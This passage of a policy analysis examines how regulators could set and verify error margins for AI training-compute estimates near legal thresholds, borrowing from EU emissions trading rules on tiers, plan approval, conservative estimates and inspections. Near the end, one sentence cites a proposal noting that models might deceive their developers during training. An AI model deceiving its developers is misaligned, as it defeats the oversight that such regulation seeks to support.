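| $9 \times 10^{24}$ | ±30% | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ to $1.17 \times 10^{25}$ | Open |
| $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | ±15% | $9.4 \times 10^{24}$ to $1.27 \times 10^{25}$ | Open |
| $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ | ±15% | $3.7 \times 10^{25}$ to $5.1 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes |
| $9 \times 10^{25}$ | ±15% | $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.04 \times 10^{26}$ | Yes |
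| $5 \times 10^{26}$ | ±5% | $4.75 \times 10^{26}$ to $5.25 \times 10^{26}$ | Yes |

The strictest accuracy requirement applies to the largest model, which clearly exceeds the threshold, but it remains unclear whether the two models near the threshold do. Because a developer's own estimate determines its tier, a developer whose estimate is just below the threshold gets the loosest error margin. If that estimate is too low, the looser margin makes the mistake harder to notice.

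### Stricter margins near a threshold

The regulator could instead set the margin by the model's distance from the threshold. For a single threshold at $10^{25}$, the margin has to be smaller than

$m_{max} = \left|\dfrac{10^{25}}{R} - 1\right|$

to settle the model's status. This gives 11% for a model at $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and 98% for one at $5 \times 10^{26}$. Applied literally, the formula would demand impossible precision from a model almost exactly at the threshold, so a practical rule needs tiers with a minimum. Suppose the regulator accepts ±30% if the estimate and the threshold differ by more than a factor of 1.5. It requires ±15% for a factor between 1.2 and 1.5, and ±5% for anything closer.

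| Best estimate (FLOP) | Factor from $10^{25}$ | Required margin | Range for the true total (FLOP) | Above $10^{25}$? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3 \times 10^{24}$ | 3.3 | ±30% | $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ to $3.9 \times 10^{24}$ | No |
| $9 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.1 | ±5% | $8.6 \times 10^{24}$ to $9.5 \times 10^{24}$ | No |
| $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 1.1 | ±5% | $1.05 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.16 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes |
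| $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ | 4.4 | ±30% | $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ to $5.7 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes |
| $9 \times 10^{25}$ | 9 | ±30% | $6.3 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.17 \times 10^{26}$ | Yes |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 50 | ±30% | $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ to $6.5 \times 10^{26}$ | Yes |

This design settles all six cases and requires more work on only two models. A developer also could not safely avoid the strict tier by reporting a low estimate. To qualify for ±30% from below, it would have to report less than $6.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If that figure is accurate to within 30%, the true total is under $8.7 \times 10^{24}$.

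A tier of ±10% may be more realistic than ±5%. The hypothetical model in the previous section had an error of ±6% even with good data for pre-training, and different rules on synthetic data changed its total by 9%. Erben and colleagues stress that both estimation methods give only approximations, partly because drivers and compilers affect how many operations the chips perform. A ±10% tier would still place the model at $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP narrowly below the threshold, but it would again be unclear whether the one at $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ exceeds it.

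It is also unclear whether such precision is worthwhile. A model trained with $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP is hardly less capable than one trained with $1.01 \times 10^{25}$, so confusing the two does little harm in itself. The main benefits are that developers know whether their models cross the threshold and can't use the margin of error to keep a series of models just below it.

### One margin and a cautious total

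A third design allows every developer a margin of error of up to ±30% but requires it to report the top of its range. The EU ETS similarly accepts cautious estimates for de-minimis source streams.

| Best estimate (FLOP) | Margin | Reported total (FLOP) | Treated as above $10^{25}$? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3 \times 10^{24}$ | ±30% | $3.9 \times 10^{24}$ | No |
| $9 \times 10^{24}$ | ±30% | $1.17 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes |
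| $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | ±30% | $1.43 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes |
| $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ | ±30% | $5.7 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes |
| $9 \times 10^{25}$ | ±30% | $1.17 \times 10^{26}$ | Yes |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ | ±30% | $6.5 \times 10^{26}$ | Yes |

The rule decides every case, but it treats the model at $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP as above the threshold even though the model is probably below it. A 30% margin in effect lowers a developer's threshold to $7.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

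The regulator could soften this by allowing a smaller margin for developers who prove their measurements are more accurate. At ±5%, the same model would have a reported total of $9.45 \times 10^{24}$ and stay below the threshold. The developer could then decide whether better measurement was worth the money. But it would also gain by claiming ±5% when the real uncertainty was ±25%, so the regulator would have to check the stated error as carefully as the total.

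The AI Act's presumption depends on the actual amount of compute, so a developer might object that guidelines can't replace that amount with an upper bound. It would be legally safer for the Commission to adjust the threshold by delegated act, as Article 51(3) allows.

### Single thresholds, several thresholds and fees

For a single threshold, the best of the three options seems to be the cautious total, with developers allowed to prove a smaller margin. It settles every case, and only developers who want to stay below the threshold have a reason to pay for more precise measurement. Setting margins by distance from the threshold achieves much the same, but the authority decides who must measure more precisely. It also leaves reports between $9.5 \times 10^{24}$ and $1.05 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP unresolved, so it would need the cautious total to decide those cases.

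With several thresholds, the cautious total causes more mistakes. If heavier duties began at $10^{26}$ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, the cautious total would also wrongly place the model at $9 \times 10^{25}$ above that threshold. Under the tiers by size, the ±15% margin would leave the model's status unclear. Setting margins by distance from the threshold would require ±5%, which is accurate enough to place the model below it, so this design suits several thresholds best.

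Requiring more accuracy near thresholds loses its advantage if the thresholds are close together. With one threshold per factor of ten in compute, about 16% of the logarithmic scale is within a factor of 1.2 of a threshold and so falls in the strict tier. With two, the share is 32%. With enough thresholds, nearly every model would fall in the strict tier, and a uniform requirement would be simpler.

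As in emissions trading, stricter margins for larger models would be the natural choice if a law charged a fee per FLOP or capped the total compute of all developers. No current AI law does either. The six models together use $6.57 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty of this sum is 4.5% with margins by size but 23% with margins by distance, because the largest model accounts for most of the total. Even at ±5%, the largest model's uncertainty of $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is more than twice the entire compute of the model at $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

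Cautious totals would work poorly under a cap, because if every developer reported 30% too much, actual compute would have to stay 23% below the cap. They would work better with a fee, because developers who proved a smaller margin of error would pay less. Going from ±30% to ±5% would reduce the compute charged by $1.25 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for the largest model and by $2.25 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for the model trained with $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The largest developer would therefore have the strongest incentive to measure accurately, even without tiers.

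### Reasons to ask more of the largest models

A regulator might want accurate figures for very large models even if the added accuracy does not change a model's status today, partly because thresholds can rise. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP because they think the present one captures too many older models. A model at $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would then be close to the threshold. Its developer could recalculate the total from its logs but could not recover data it had never collected.

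A stronger reason is that one model's compute figure can determine the duties of other developers. Erben and colleagues discuss a "dynamic" threshold, for example one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. If the largest run used $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the threshold would be $5 \times 10^{25}$. But if the figure for that run could be off by 30%, the threshold could be anywhere from $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ to $6.5 \times 10^{25}$, and whether another company's model at $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ exceeded it would depend on the error. The one-third rule for modified models already has a similar effect. With the same 30% error, a third of the largest model's original compute could be anywhere from $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ to $2.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

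Better figures would also improve statistics on AI progress. When developers do not publish enough detail, Epoch AI has to infer a model's training compute from its benchmark results. But growth rates depend on ratios, so consistent methods matter more for measuring them than narrow error margins. If every developer reported 20% too little every year, the growth rate would still be correct.

Comparing totals with chip records may not reveal even a large error. An error of 30% at $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP is equivalent to about 12,000 H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation, while at $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP it is equivalent to about 220. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the capacity of the largest known data centre at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, enough to do even the larger amount of work in about three days.

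Chip records also cover far more than the run in question. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models). Final training runs account for only a minority of spending on research and development compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The total number of chips therefore limits how large a training run could be, but it is little help in judging whether the developer's figure is 30% too low.

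Large developers can afford more accurate measurement, though that alone does not make it useful. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that training with $10^{25}$ FLOP costs roughly $7 million. At that rate, if careful measurement cost $500,000 per model, it would add about 8% to the cost of training a model with $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, but 0.14% for one with $5 \times 10^{26}$. Together, these reasons support a moderately strict margin, perhaps ±10%, for the handful of largest models, especially if the threshold or other companies' duties depend on them, but they do not require a full set of tiers by size.

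### Why categories would fall behind

Any design with size categories has to account for growth in training compute. The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months, according to figures Epoch AI updated in November 2026.

Categories based on past averages, like those in the EU ETS, would lag far behind growth in training compute. If the compute used to train a developer's largest model grows fivefold each year, this year's figure is 32 times the average of the previous eight years, the period the EU ETS currently uses, and 12 times the average of the previous three. The developer would pass through a category that spans a factor of ten, like category B in the EU ETS, in about 17 months, compared with 78 years for a plant whose emissions grew by 3% a year.

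The EU ETS's tolerance for a single unusual year would not help either, because a growing developer that crosses a limit will normally exceed it by much more with its next model.

When a plant's past average emissions are no longer representative, the European Commission has the operator use a conservative estimate of future emissions instead. A compute regulator would normally have to rely on estimates of future use. It could classify each model by the compute its developer plans to use, which the developer has to estimate before training anyway.

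The category limits would also become outdated. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over $10^{26}$ FLOP. Epoch AI projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028. A tier meant for a few exceptional models would soon apply to dozens, including many no longer near the frontier.

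Data centres show the same shift. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a single Microsoft site to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 was OpenAI's most advanced model when it came out in 2023.

The regulator could raise the limits regularly. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the legal threshold twice a year and calculate that each review would have to account for training compute about doubling. The accuracy categories could follow the same schedule, though developers would be less certain which margin their next model had to meet.

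Growth in training compute may slow. The length of training runs has been growing about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach an economic limit of around nine months by about 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, and a developer would still pass through a factor-of-ten size category in 22 months. Margins based on distance from a legal threshold avoid most of this problem because they need no size categories. They change only when a legal threshold does.

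### Replacing the €80 price

The cost test in the emissions rules values each tonne of reduced uncertainty at €80. An equivalent test for compute needs a substitute for that price.

The cost of compute could be used to put a price on accuracy, but it measures what a developer pays for its chips, which has little to do with the harm from a wrong figure. At $7 million for $10^{25}$ FLOP, narrowing the margin from 30% to 5% would be worth $87.5 million for the model at $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and $1.6 million for the one at $9 \times 10^{24}$. The authority could therefore demand far more spending on the larger model, even though its status is already clear. The price would also need frequent updates. Epoch AI finds that AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, so the same improvement in accuracy would be worth less than half as much after two years.

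A better candidate for a threshold is the value of classifying a model correctly:

$B = V \times (p_{curr} - p_{new})$

$B$ is the benefit, and $V$ is a fixed amount that the law assigns to a correct classification. The two $p$ terms are the probabilities that the model's actual compute and its estimate are on opposite sides of the threshold, with the current margin of error and with the improved one. The following table applies the formula with $V$ set at €15 million, the fixed amount in the AI Act's provision on fines. It assumes normally distributed errors and an improvement from ±30% to ±5%, both at 95% confidence.

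| Best estimate (FLOP) | Chance of misclassification at ±30% | Chance of misclassification at ±5% | Benefit of the improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3 \times 10^{24}$ | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| $7 \times 10^{24}$ | 0.3% | Practically zero | €38,000 |
| $9 \times 10^{24}$ | 23% | Under 0.01% | €3.5 million |
| $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 28% | 0.02% | €4.1 million |
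| $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero |

The formula sets margins according to a model's distance from the threshold without using tiers, because the benefit disappears for models far from the threshold. It would also work with several thresholds if the regulator added up the benefits for each.

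But the amounts near the threshold are too high. At the price Erben and colleagues cite, training the model at $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP costs about $6.3 million, and a regulator could not sensibly ask the developer to spend more than half that amount on measurement. An honest mistake about a borderline model does much less harm than the violations that fines punish, so $V$ should be lower. With $V$ at €1 million, the benefit would be €234,000. The law could also cap the required spending at, say, 1% of training cost, or about $63,000 for this model. That might pay for an engineer to check the operation count and record the chips' own counters, though nobody seems to have published what such work costs.

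Using a single $V$ also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A model wrongly placed below the threshold escapes evaluations and security requirements that the law intended for it, while the developer of a model wrongly placed above it pays for duties it did not owe. A regulator that considered the first mistake worse could assign it a higher value, which would require more precision from developers just below the threshold than from those just above. A developer that wanted to avoid the expense of more precise measurement could accept the heavier duties, and the authority would then not need a more precise figure to classify the model.

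## Approving compute plans, handling changes and checking results

A required margin of error is of little use unless someone checks the developer's method before training and the result afterwards. In the EU ETS, the competent authority approves the method and can correct the result. A regulator could do the same for compute, but it would have less time. An emissions plan covers a plant that may run for decades, while Erben and colleagues estimate that a typical large training run lasts two to six months.

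### Approving the developer or the training run

An authority could approve one plan per developer, much as emissions trading authorities in the EU approve one per installation. The developer's rules for labelling jobs, reading counters and filling gaps in logs would probably stay the same from model to model, so the authority would review them only once. But the formulae for calculating compute depend on the model, and those for a text model that uses all its parameters would give the wrong answer for a mixture-of-experts model.

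Approving each training run separately solves this, but the developer then waits for a decision every time, and the authority rereads the same labelling rules. The authority also has to decide at the right moment. Erben and colleagues describe six points at which a developer learns more about the compute a model will need. The last column of the table, added here, shows what an authority could settle at each point.

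| Point | Time | What the developer knows | What the authority could settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Approximate model size, maximum available compute | Boundary and data controls |
| Architecture design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, amount of training data | Formula for each component |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested architecture and settings | Expected utilisation and its error |
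| Commitment of pre-training resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, chips committed | Estimated total |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements | Corrections to the estimate |
| End of training | Usually 2–6 months later | Compute actually used | Final total |

(Scaling experiments are small training runs that help a developer predict how a large one will go.)

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the authority when they commit resources to pre-training. By then, developers can reliably estimate how much compute they will need but have not yet used most of it. The study gives inconsistent figures for how long before training this happens: a few days to two weeks in its table, but one to three weeks and three to four weeks in different parts of its summary. Even four weeks would be tight for approving a whole plan, since emissions authorities take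 a few weeks or months to do this.

However, an authority can judge a method without a reliable total. The formula for each component follows from the architecture, which the developer knows one to three months before training. A workable arrangement would therefore be for the developer to get a general plan approved once, then submit a short "run sheet" for each large run. It would send any new formulae as soon as it has settled the architecture, and the figures when it commits the chips. In the last days before training, the authority would only have to check the figures.

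Much of the run sheet could come from the information that Erben and colleagues want in a notification: the chips allocated to each phase, the expected utilisation and number format, the estimation method with its assumptions, the shortest and longest planned duration, and a timetable. The two durations turn the estimate into a range. If pre-training uses $10^{23}$ FLOP a day and may last 60 to 80 days, it will need between $6 \times 10^{24}$ and $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

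The approval requirement would have to start well below the legal threshold to cover developers whose formula puts a model just under it. A starting point of $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would cover every model above the threshold unless its developer had underestimated the compute by more than half.

Some developers may replace separate training runs with continuous updates to one model, which would leave no single moment of commitment. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer notify the authority when it commits to a training programme that it expects to exceed the threshold within a defined period. The developer could submit a run sheet at the same time and renew it, for example, every six months.

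### Staff and expertise

National authorities share supervision of the EU ETS's 8,704 installations, whereas the European Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, through the AI Office. Having a single enforcer should prevent the differences between countries found in emissions trading. The AI Office also has far fewer cases to handle.

The current threshold covers more than the 10 to 20 leading models that Erben and colleagues would select, but nobody knows exactly how many it covers. Their projections for three dates in 2025 and 2026 ranged from 25 models to about 2,000. Epoch AI's count of 33 publicly disclosed models is near the bottom of that range.

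A rough calculation shows how the workload depends on the design. Suppose there are 15 developers, and that reviewing a full or general plan takes 20 working days, a run sheet three and a significant change five. Every second run has one such change, inspecting a developer takes ten days a year, and an official works 220 days. These figures are guesses, but they give the following numbers of full-time reviewers in the first year:

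| Design | 40 runs a year | 300 runs a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full plan for each run | 5 | 31 |
| General plan for each developer, plus run sheets | 3 | 10 |

At the current scale, either design needs only a handful of people, but they would have to know a great deal and be available whenever a developer was about to start training.

Finding people with the right knowledge is probably harder than paying for them. An emissions official can rely on accredited laboratories, manufacturers' specifications and state supervision of meters. A reviewer of a compute plan has data sheets for the chips, but no official certificate for a utilisation reading or an operation count. With only 15 developers, there are also few similar plans to compare it with.

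Erben and colleagues favour a permanent body with its own technical staff over committees that meet occasionally. They are discussing how to update thresholds, but the argument applies equally to approving plans, because reviewers learn from one plan what to ask about the next. Outside help is scarce, and accredited verifiers of compute totals do not seem to exist yet. External evaluators test what models can do, and the European Commission notes that their field is still developing and that its methods may be inconsistent at first.

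The people who approve a plan may be reluctant to find fault with it later, so the regulator could have one team approve plans and another check totals. The two teams would need to share what they learn. In emissions trading, Article 70 of the MRR (European Union, 2024) requires member states to set up an efficient exchange of information between the authorities that approve plans and those that accept reports.

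### A training run that changes

Suppose a developer has approval to train a model with $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Pre-training is to take 70 days at $10^{23}$ FLOP a day, with a maximum of 80 days on the run sheet, and reinforcement learning is to take another $10^{24}$ FLOP. Four things then happen, each of which resembles a situation in the emissions rules:

| Event | Closest emissions rule | Does the developer need approval? |
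| --- | --- | --- |
| A fault on day 40 forces a return to the version saved on day 35 | Emissions from emergencies and start-ups count | No, but it counts the repeated days |
| The developer extends pre-training by five days | The plant burns more fuel, measured in the same way | No, as the total is still within 80 days |
| It switches some of the work from a 16-bit to an 8-bit format | Change to a fixed value in the plan | Yes, unless the plan already gives both peak values |
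| It adds a second stage of reinforcement learning, measured in a new way | New source stream and new method | Yes |

The Commission's guidelines leave open whether work that a developer discards after a fault counts as training compute. The emissions rules suggest that it should, as does the fictitious plan's rule that doubtful jobs count. The developer could easily miss this work by counting only the tokens used to train the final model. In this example, the repeated days and the extension each add $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, bringing the total to $9 \times 10^{24}$.

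Under the approved plan, the developer measures reinforcement learning compute with hardware counters on reserved chips. The second stage runs on chips that also answer customers' requests to an older model, so the counters include unrelated work. The developer proposes to count tokens instead. If the authority needs four weeks to decide, the parallel-monitoring rule would require the developer to use both methods in the meantime. Suppose the counters show $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and the token count gives $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The model's total is then either $1.02 \times 10^{25}$ or $9.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so the authority's choice of method determines whether the model exceeds the EU threshold.

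The authority should therefore find out where the difference of $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP comes from. If the older model has 100 billion active parameters, customers' requests would explain the difference only if they totalled about two trillion tokens, which the developer can check in its service logs. If the logged total is half that, the token formula is probably leaving something out.

The AI Act's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission may expire before the authority decides. The developer would be wise to send a provisional notification, since one of its two totals already exceeds the threshold.

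Logging equipment may also break down during a run. When the equivalent happens at a plant, Article 23 of the European Union text has the operator temporarily use the best method it can, or a conservative estimate if it cannot meet any tier. The operator must tell the authority without undue delay why it has departed from the plan, what method it is using, how it is restoring the approved one, and when it expects to finish. An AI developer could send a similar notice on the day its counters failed and continue training.

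Changes can continue after release, and the European Commission treats the provider's later development as part of the same model. A compute plan would therefore stay open as long as the developer kept improving the model. The regulator could ask for a verified total at release and another whenever later training had added, say, 10%.

### What a delay would cost

If the developer had to stop pre-training for the four weeks, its chips would lose 28 days of work at $10^{23}$ FLOP a day. That work would be worth almost \$2 million at the price Erben and colleagues cite, about \$7 million for $10^{25}$ FLOP. The whole planned training run would cost \$5.6 million. For a model trained with $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP over six months, the same pause would cost about \$54 million.

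The developer would lose less computing time if it could use the chips for other work. Falling behind competitors might harm the developer more. The training compute of leading models is growing fivefold a year, which is about 13% in four weeks.

In emissions trading, a plant does not normally have to shut down while the authority considers a change to its plan. Training could likewise continue. If the authority refused the change, the developer would have to use the total from the approved method, so it would have a reason to submit changes early and to keep collecting the data that method needs. The authority would control only how the developer counts compute, and could not use a dispute over the plan to stop a model it considered dangerous.

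### How authorities check emissions reports

The verifier is the first to check an annual emissions report, and looks for non-conformities and misstatements. The European Union (2021) version of the verification rules defines a "non-conformity" as anything the operator does, or fails to do, contrary to its permit and approved plan. A "misstatement" is an omission, misrepresentation or error in the data. The current definition from the European Union (2025) excludes uncertainty that the MRR permits, so a figure is not a misstatement just because an approved meter is slightly imprecise.

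A misstatement is "material" if it exceeds a set level or could affect how the authority treats the report. For compute, the second condition would matter more, since even a small error can put a model near a threshold on the wrong side of it.

Article 6 of the EU MRR requires operators to document their data and assumptions so that the verifier and the authority can reproduce the result. Operators must keep these records for at least ten years. The public can see emissions reports, although operators may mark information as commercially sensitive. If regulators published compute totals, outside researchers could compare them with their own estimates.

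If the verified report is missing or breaks the rules, the authority makes a conservative estimate. The European Commission's *Making conservative estimates for emissions in accordance with Article 70* (2013) explains how. It dates from the time of the first MRR, but the power it describes is still in force. The authority should aim for an estimate that is at least as high as the true emissions 95% of the time. It proceeds in five steps:

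1. It works out which part of the data is missing or wrong, starting from the approved plan. Often this is only one source stream or one factor.
2. It asks the operator for substitutes, such as readings from a second meter or samples that the laboratory has kept.
3. It assesses the risks, using the operator's own risk assessment and the verifier's.
4. It decides whether to visit the site.
5. It chooses a method of filling the gap and adds a safety margin.

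According to the European Commission, a report is most often missing because the operator forgot to send it or verification is late. In these cases, the authority can use the existing data without adding anything.

When data really are missing, how much the authority adds depends on what it knows. If it fills the gap with an average of past records, it adds twice the standard deviation of those records. Suppose a developer's compute report leaves out a 30-day stage of reinforcement learning on 1,000 H100s. In earlier stages, utilisation averaged 30% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so the authority would assume 38%. The stage then counts as $9.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP instead of the $7.7 \times 10^{23}$ that the average would give.

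If there are no usable statistics, the European Commission suggests agreeing on the highest plausible value, because people find that easier than agreeing on a percentage to add. For example, the authority and the developer might expect utilisation of 40% and agree that more than 46% is extremely unlikely. If "extremely unlikely" means outside a 99% range, the top of the corresponding 95% range is 44.6%.

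A developer just below the threshold would have a reason to keep good records, because a high estimate could put its model over it. For a model already far above the threshold, the estimate would change nothing, and the regulator would have to rely on fines. The AI Act also does not appear to give the Commission a power like the one in Article 70. The Commission can classify a model that a developer failed to notify, but it would presumably need evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

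### How a regulator could check a compute total

The easiest check is to compare estimates from different methods. Erben and colleagues consider this highly feasible because the Commission can already request the necessary information. But the developer supplies all of these figures, including those for energy use, and could make them agree by falsifying its logs. To detect that, the authority or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

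Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, which are a more independent source. For billing and maintenance, they already record how many chips a customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected. Erben and colleagues explain that renting tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for long enough is evidence of a large training run. The hardware-based formula gives an upper bound on the run's size, because some of the chips may have done other work.

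This does not help much if the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company. A developer could also split its training between several providers, so that none sees the whole run. Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission obtain their records. As a voluntary alternative, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers ask their providers for the data and submit it as proof.

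The authority can also compare a model's performance with its reported compute, because a model that does unusually well may have used more than its developer disclosed. Erben and colleagues would use this comparison for spot checks on models reported to be far below the threshold. An unusually good result is only a reason to ask questions, because better data or training methods can also produce one.

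On a visit, inspectors could check a sample of job labels. If 5% of jobs are mislabelled, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one mislabelled job. But mislabelling one job that occupied 5,000 chips for a month matters more than mislabelling a thousand short tests, so larger jobs should have a higher chance of selection. With about 20 leading models, the authority could check a sample of jobs for each one.

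Employees may know about a false label that no sample would reveal. The EU's whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues would extend protected reporting channels to the staff of cloud providers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds whistleblower protection in most frameworks, but not in New York's RAISE Act.

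### Finding undeclared runs

These inspections cover only training runs that the regulator knows about. To find others, it has to look for the chips they run on. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud providers identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute, much as banks identify theirs to prevent money laundering. For companies with their own chips, the regulator could keep a map of large clusters, using company announcements, compulsory reports and chip makers' sales records. Satellite images and energy use might reveal other clusters, though the researchers regard such surveillance as a last resort.

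The reporting threshold for clusters would have to be low. The US executive order of 2023 set it at a theoretical $10^{20}$ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach the EU's $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold in three days. A cluster a tenth as large would be exempt from reporting but would reach the EU threshold in 29 days.

In principle, chips could keep their own tamper-resistant logs for inspectors to read. Erben and colleagues think this could be highly effective against false totals and undeclared runs, but the technology is not available yet and would require governments, chip makers, cloud providers and developers worldwide to cooperate.

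### What approval can and cannot prevent

Approving plans does nothing about undeclared runs. It might even encourage them slightly, because a developer that declares a run has to write a plan and answer questions about it. Emissions trading has the same problem. When an installation should have been in the EU ETS but had no monitoring plan, the European Commission treats its entire data flow as a gap, but adds that the data may still exist. A regulator that discovered a hidden run could likewise try to reconstruct its total compute from electricity bills and cloud invoices.

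Approval is a better safeguard against incomplete plans. A reviewer who sees no entry for synthetic data can ask whether the developer uses any. If the developer says no, the reviewer can do little to disprove it from the documents, and only later checks on the jobs could expose the omission.

Approval should also stop a developer from choosing its method after seeing the results. It is less effective when the developer can predict those results. After its scaling experiments, a developer can predict fairly well what compute figure each permitted method will give, and can submit the method with the lowest. The authority could therefore ask the developer to provide a forecast from every method it has considered, and to explain its choice if it prefers the method with the lowest forecast.

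An approved method can still be wrong. Suppose an authority accepts $6PD$ for a model with the shape of Llama 3.1 405B, and the developer then trains it entirely on texts of 131,072 tokens. Because $6PD$ leaves out attention, the developer would report $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for a run that used about $1.4 \times 10^{25}$. The developer might argue that it had followed the plan exactly.

The emissions rules give the operator only limited protection in such a case. Verifiers must report a breach of the MRR even if the authority has approved the plan, and the operator must change a method that has produced incorrect data. For compute, it would be fair to correct the total and the model's resulting legal status, but unfair to fine a developer that had described its method honestly.

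Such mistakes are more likely because the authority depends on the developer's knowledge. A reviewer with less experience than the developer's engineers could easily have approved the wrong operation counts that NVIDIA's researchers found. Approval can't solve this, because it relies on the same reviewer. With a list of standard formulae, fewer cases would need expert judgement, and the authority could have outside specialists recalculate the total for any new type of model.

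### Proposals for approving training itself

Recent proposals for licensing AI mostly concern what a model might do, and would give a regulator more power than approving a counting method would. In the United States, government intervention in 2026 has focused on the release of models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation reports in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. The group calls this a de facto licensing scheme.

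In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Secrecy is a serious defect in any approval procedure, because developers can't tell what they have to do and outsiders can't tell whether the authority treats developers equally. An emissions authority, by contrast, has to judge plans against published rules.

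Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines the federal framework that OpenAI published on 2 June, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. The framework appeared alongside a draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, "or initiated the training of", a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Duties could therefore begin during training. A developer would need an estimate of its training compute by then, but the definition does not require it to wait for approval.

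ControlAI, a campaign group, goes further and proposes three types of licence, including one for training any model above $10^{25}$ FLOP. The version written for use in any country would require applicants to submit detailed plans for reducing risks. The training licence would make the compute figure more important than it is now, because a developer that estimated $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP could start training without a licence. The regulator would have to decide how developers should estimate compute before it could enforce the requirement.

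The case for acting this early is that some dangers may arise before release. The Carnegie Endowment's (2025) proposal for preventive regulation of the most advanced systems mentions models that might deceive their developers during training, and a check at release would come too late for that.

One objection is that an official who sees only a plan has little evidence about the model's risks. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that information from before training may be of limited use in assessing those risks. They also consider the proposed threshold too low. It might make developers of models well behind the frontier wait weeks for a licence. In the United States, a developer could challenge the requirement as a restraint on free speech, though a court might well uphold a carefully limited scheme.

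Even lighter rules have been contested. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also used a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. CSIS says the bill would have placed obligations on compute providers and auditors as well as developers. Its successor, SB 53, applies only to developers, so the state lacks the outside records that could show whether a developer's compute total is right.
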